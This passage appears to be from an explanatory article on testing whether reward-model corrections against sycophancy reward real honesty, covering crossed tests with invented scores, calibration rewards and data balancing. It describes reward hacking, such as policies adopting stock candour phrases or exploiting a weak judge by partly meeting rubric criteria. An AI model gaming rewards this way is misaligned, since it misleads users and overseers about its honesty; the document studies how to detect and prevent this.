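The wording may also come from documents about how the model should behave. Hillebrandt counted the words in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it wants from the model. "Honesty" appears 34 times, and "genuinely" is unusually common there compared with ordinary English. A model trained on such a text could pick up its vocabulary without any reward for sounding honest. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the constitution caused the habit.

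System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, can hide a model's habits as well as create them. Synowiec compared versions of Claude's published system prompts and found that the one for Sonnet tells the model not to use the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic evidently wanted fewer of these words, two of which signal sincerity. The ban affects only conversations that include the prompt, so the words could become less frequent in Anthropic's own app while the same model kept its habit elsewhere.

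## How to test whether a correction rewards honesty itself

A count of stock phrases measures vocabulary, and a sycophancy score measures how readily a model agrees with people or praises them. A developer could report either as evidence of honesty, though neither measures it. Psychologists face the same problem when they design tests for qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure.

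*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to tests of language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out why many of those tests need the scrutiny: AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if a good score were the same as the ability.

### What an honesty score has to measure

Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. The last column of the table applies each to a reward model's score for honesty.

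| Kind of validity | What the test must do | Example for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Look like a reasonable test of the quality | Include users who state false beliefs |
| Content | Cover every important part of the quality | Also include users who are right, and questions where doubt is justified |
| Convergent | Agree with other measures of the same quality | Score answers higher when they match an answer key |
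| Discriminant | Not track measures of other qualities | Give no bonus when only the wording sounds more candid |
| Criterion | Predict an outcome that matters | Predict whether a policy trained on the score becomes more honest |

The usual sycophancy test appears to measure sycophancy, but it covers only cases where the user is wrong. It also doesn't check whether the reward model is responding to substance or to tone. The answer that corrects the user often differs from the agreeing one in both, so a reward model can pass by responding to tone alone.

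An accuracy test also measures honesty imperfectly, because an answer can be wrong without being dishonest, for example when the model has learned a false fact. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only questions that the model judges correctly when the user expresses no view, as Fein and colleagues did. If the model then favours a false answer when the user suggests it, ignorance probably isn't the reason.

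The strength of the user's evidence matters too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, because a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can turn out to be right. In the simplest honesty test, therefore, the user states an opinion without an argument. A fuller test would vary the strength of the evidence.

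### A crossed test

A crossed test tries every combination of several features, in this case three: whether the user is right, whether the answer agrees with the user, and whether it contains a candour marker. In the earlier question about rice, one user says that India was the largest producer in 2020 and another says that it was China. The reward model scores "It was India" and "It was China" for both users, with and without "Many people get this wrong" in front, so each question needs only eight scores.

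The scores below are invented. They describe a reward model after a correction against agreement.

| User | Answer | With marker | Plain | Value of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Disagrees (correct) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Agrees (incorrect) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Right | Agrees (correct) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Right | Disagrees (incorrect) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

This reward model passes the usual sycophancy test. When the user is wrong, the correct answer scores 2.0 and the incorrect one 1.2 if both contain the marker, and 1.0 and 0 if neither does. Adding users who are right doesn't expose a problem as long as both answers contain the marker or both lack it, since the correct answer still scores higher, by 1.6 to 1.4 with the marker and 1.0 to 0.2 without it.

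The fault appears only when the incorrect answer has the marker and the correct one is plain. The incorrect answer then wins by 1.2 to 1.0 when the user is wrong and by 1.4 to 1.0 when the user is right. On average the marker is worth 1.0 points, while taking the correct side is worth

(0.8 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.7

A policy can therefore gain more by adding the phrase than by getting the answer right. Overall accuracy would obscure this, because the reward model ranks the correct answer first in six of the eight possible comparisons, or 75%.

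The table also shows two smaller warning signs. The marker adds 1.2 points to incorrect answers but only 0.8 on average to correct ones, so it raises scores most where doing so is most harmful. Disagreeing answers also score 0.2 points more on average than agreeing ones, although the test has equal numbers of right and wrong users, which is a slight bias towards reflexive disagreement.

To find out whether the correction created the bonus for the marker, developers would need to run the test before and after the correction, each time comparing the marker with a neutral opening of the same length.

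A good reward model doesn't have to give every marker a value of zero. "I have to push back on that" is misleading before an answer that repeats the user's claim, so it should lower the score there. Fein and colleagues propose an ordering in which a hedge raises the score of a wrong answer and slightly lowers the score of a right one. For "Many people get this wrong", a value of zero is reasonable if the statement is true, and a penalty is reasonable if it is false. Developers should therefore write down the ordering they want for each phrase before they run the test.

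Parts of this design already exist. Fein and colleagues crossed correctness with hedging but did not include a user's opinion. RM-Bench, the audit set for style, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more favourable length or formatting, the kind of mismatch that exposed the fault above. Nobody appears to have crossed all three features for stock disagreement phrases or corrective framing.

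### Why passing the crossed test is still not enough

Even a thorough crossed test covers only a fixed set of answers, but what a policy learns also depends on which answers it already tends to give.

This example uses the invented scores for a user who is right, with β = 0.5, and two starting policies. Both policies answer correctly 60% of the time and use the marker 30% of the time. The first uses the marker only in correct answers, producing 30% marked and correct, 30% plain and correct, and 40% plain and incorrect answers. The second uses it only in incorrect answers, producing 60% plain and correct, 30% marked and incorrect, and 10% plain and incorrect answers. Multiplying each share by e^(r/β) and rescaling gives the ideal trained policies.

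| Starting policy | Correct, before → after | Uses the marker, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only in correct answers | 60% → 94% | 30% → 72% |
| Marker only in incorrect answers | 60% → 47% | 30% → 52% |

The same reward model makes one policy much more accurate and the other less accurate. The crossed test gives the same eight scores in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general point in their theorem about audit sets.

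### Checks on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing how policies behave after optimisation. Developers optimise the same starting policy separately against the original and corrected reward models, then compare the resulting policies' answers.

Developers should repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies of different lineages and report each result separately. In the example above, a developer who tested only the first policy would have reported a large gain in accuracy. Averaging the two results would also mislead, because it would make a clear success and a clear failure look like a modest improvement.

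Audit sets can still screen out poor reward models. In a 2025 experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. They judged the results using the other reward models in turn as the standard of quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

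Developers also have to measure features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and mention formatting and hedges as further candidates. After a correction against agreement, developers should also measure vague answers, refusals, stock disagreement phrases and corrective framing. They should count the last two separately from hedges, because hedges could become less common as disagreement phrases and corrective framing become more common, or the reverse.

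Developers can't rely on intuition alone to decide what else to include. In 2026, Wang and colleagues built an automated search for reward-model biases and applied it to Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Of 17 candidate features, 10 tended to raise the reward model's score even though a stronger AI judge preferred answers without them. They included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to count. These results come from rewritten answers, and Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model, so developers would still have to look for the features in the policy's own answers.

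The measure of quality needs a different standard from the reward model's. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a policy with a weak AI judge that marked answers against a rubric. As training went on, the judge credited the policy with meeting more criteria. A stronger panel of judges rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% later. The policy had learned to earn credit by meeting only part of a criterion or leaving the weak judge to infer the rest. A judge that mistakes a phrase that signals disagreement for actual disagreement would have the same weakness, so honesty tests should use answer keys wherever they exist.

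A change in the scale of the scores acts like a change in β, so it can also hide side effects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. If the standard deviation has halved, developers can double the corrected scores and run the test again.

If quality falls, applying the correction at partial strength can help to explain why. For a correction that subtracts a feature's estimated contribution from the reward, the weaker versions are

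corrected reward = original reward − c × (estimated contribution of agreement)

with c between 0 and 1. Suppose accuracy is 70% without the correction and 66% at full strength. If it is 74% at half strength, the correction was simply too strong. If it is 68% at half strength and no other value of c gives more than 70%, the correction has probably removed something useful. Developers who also plot the use of markers against c can see whether the most accurate version is the one with the most stock phrases.

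When neither quality nor any tracked feature changes, Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring the KL divergence between the two trained policies. A value of zero means that the correction had no effect on the policy. A larger value means that the policy changed in a way the developers were not measuring, which is a good reason to read its answers.

### What 30 published corrections reported

None of the 30 published works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey supplied enough evidence to certify that a correction succeeded. Twelve reported better answers from the corrected policy, but certification would also require showing that no irrelevant feature on a stated list had changed. Only three of the twelve tracked any other feature in the policy's own answers. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals. Some of the reported gains are large. In 2026, Kim and colleagues added rewritten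 pairs to the training data to correct for length, and their policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%, with shorter answers. Only a serious side effect would cancel such a gain, but the policy could easily have picked up a new habit at the same time.

Papadatos and Freedman, whose method subtracts a classifier's estimate of sycophancy from the reward, tested the answers that the corrected score selected. They drew up to 32 answers from an open chat model about each of 300 poems. With the reward model UltraRM, selecting from more answers made the feedback more sycophantic under the original score and less sycophantic under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, selecting from more answers already reduced sycophancy under the original score, and the correction reduced it further.

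But they did not measure the quality of the selected feedback. Less flattering feedback on a poem might be perceptive, or it might be a stock criticism that would fit any poem. Lamparth and colleagues place the work among the thirteen with no usable evidence about quality. The same group includes the two representation-based corrections tested on "Yes, you are right." *Beyond Reward Hacking* is among the twelve with better results because of its experiments with restaurant and film reviews, which targeted a bias other than agreement.

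The survey's standard is strict, and some of the omissions are excusable because researchers who publish a correction can't test every habit a policy might learn. Lamparth and colleagues say that the makers of audit sets would have to support such tests before different methods could be compared.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

Developers can design a reward that false modesty doesn't increase, rather than looking for false modesty after training. One way is to have the policy state its confidence as a number and reward it for matching that number to how often it is correct.

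Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, a measure that dates from 1950. The policy gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A program checks the answer and sets a = 1 if it is right and a = 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

(q − a)²

Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on questions of a certain kind. If it says 90%, the penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, which averages

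0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

If it says 50% to sound modest, the penalty is 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. If it claims to be certain, the average is 0.10. In general, when the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on the probability the policy states. The second is smallest when q = p, so the penalty is always lowest when the policy states the true probability, and it rises if the policy expresses too little or too much confidence.

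The Brier penalty alone has a flaw. A policy could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, say 0%, and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, works through the extreme cases. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. For a policy that states its true probability of being correct, p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability honestly.

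A logarithmic penalty would not work, even though it also favours the true probability, because it has no upper limit. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the penalty averages 0.69, while the reward for correctness averages only 0.5. The policy's average score would be −0.19 if it tried to answer correctly and 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the Brier penalty, the average score for trying is 0.25.

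Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The other datasets are six sets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions that the model had not trained on.

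| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

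The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Stated confidence also began to help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a correct HotpotQA answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one was 69%, compared with no better than even without the reward. In a second experiment, on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

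The third row of the table is the most relevant to candour markers. That model wrote a passage about its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, which looks like careful self-examination, but its confidence was nearly as far off as before. When Damani and colleagues removed the passage from the model trained with the calibration reward, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Most of the improvement came from the reward, and writing about uncertainty added a little.

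Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate a stronger model's uncertainty analyses before training it on mathematics. That version had the lowest calibration error, 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect that the extra examples erased some of its earlier knowledge.

A separate classifier can also improve calibration. One trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right had calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. That is a good result, but it requires a second large model, and the policy itself remains overconfident.

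An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its probabilities for one question added up to more than 100%. In the main experiments, no users state an opinion. A model could be well calibrated on neutral questions and still raise its confidence in a false answer when the user seems to want that answer. The crossed test would reveal this if each answer included a stated probability.

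The method requires that somebody can check the answer and that the policy states its confidence as a number. Conversations in which people want approval often meet neither requirement. No answer key exists for whether an essay is moving or a friend deserves an apology, and most assistants express doubt in words. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" doesn't affect the reward unless developers decide which probability it stands for. Stock disagreement phrases don't affect it at all, so the reward neither encourages a policy to adopt them nor discourages it from using those it already has.

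### Correcting several features at once

If a correction against agreement leaves a bonus for markers, developers can remove that bonus as well. In the invented crossed test, the marker was worth 1.0 points on average. Subtracting 1.0 from every answer that contains it gives these scores:

| User | Answer | With marker | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Disagrees (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Agrees (incorrect) | 0.2 | 0 |
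| Right | Agrees (correct) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Right | Disagrees (incorrect) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The correct answer now wins all eight comparisons, which is an improvement. But the marker's value is zero only on average. It still adds 0.2 points to incorrect answers and subtracts 0.4 from correct answers that agree. Subtracting the same amount everywhere can't remove a bonus that varies between kinds of answers.

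Fein and colleagues' activation projection can also remove several features together. It first makes their directions perpendicular so that it doesn't remove the same component twice. According to Lamparth and colleagues, linear corrections of a fixed reward give the same result whether two features are removed together or one after the other. The order can matter if developers re-estimate the second feature after removing the first, or use a nonlinear correction for one of them, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

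They also warn that related features may share information about quality, so removing everything associated with them could leave the reward model less able to recognise a good answer. Removing a whole list of features from the scores on an audit set also does not remove them from the policy's answers. After checking those answers, a developer can claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel", in Lamparth and colleagues' words. That claim would still be true if the policy dropped "I have to push back on that", which is on the list, and continued the habit with "Let me be straight with you", which is not.

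If developers add a detector of markers to the reward, the detector can become a target of optimisation.

### Balancing markers in the training data

Developers can also prevent the bonus from forming by making markers equally common in winning and losing answers. In the earlier example, the answer with the taught phrase won 90% of the time, so the best-fitting bonus was ln 9, or 2.2 points. If that answer wins half the time, the best-fitting bonus is ln 1, or zero.

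Developers need to balance wins between marked and plain answers separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. If the two groups are the same size, marked answers could win half of all pairs by winning every pair in which the user is wrong and losing every pair in which the user is right. A reward model that can tell whether the user is wrong could then predict every result from the marker, without learning what a correct answer looks like. When the user is wrong, it would score a marked answer that repeats the mistake above a plain one that corrects it. Each group should also include pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a marked incorrect one.

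How developers achieve the balance may matter as much as the balance itself. The nearest precedent is the length-balancing method of Singhal and colleagues, which Bu and colleagues tried on WebGPT in 2025. It lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.2 points, and the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. The policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the method had replaced a preference for long answers with pressure towards short ones.

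Adding pairs has had better results. Kim and colleagues' large gain came from added pairs. Liu and colleagues (2025) also had a large gain after adding pairs that matched answers with different prompts, so that features unrelated to the prompt would stop predicting the winner. Their policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33% to 52%, although the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell by four points. The studies used different models and data, so we can't conclude from them that adding pairs is better in general.

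Adding preference pairs for candour markers should be fairly easy, because a developer can insert or delete an opening phrase without rewriting the answer. Hedges are harder to handle because some are warranted. If they are equally common in preferred and rejected answers, whatever the quality of the answer, the reward model learns to ignore them, including those that warn users of a likely mistake. To keep such warnings, developers need pairs in which a hedged wrong answer is preferred to a plain wrong one, and a plain right answer is preferred to a hedged right one. Building those pairs again requires knowing which answers are right.
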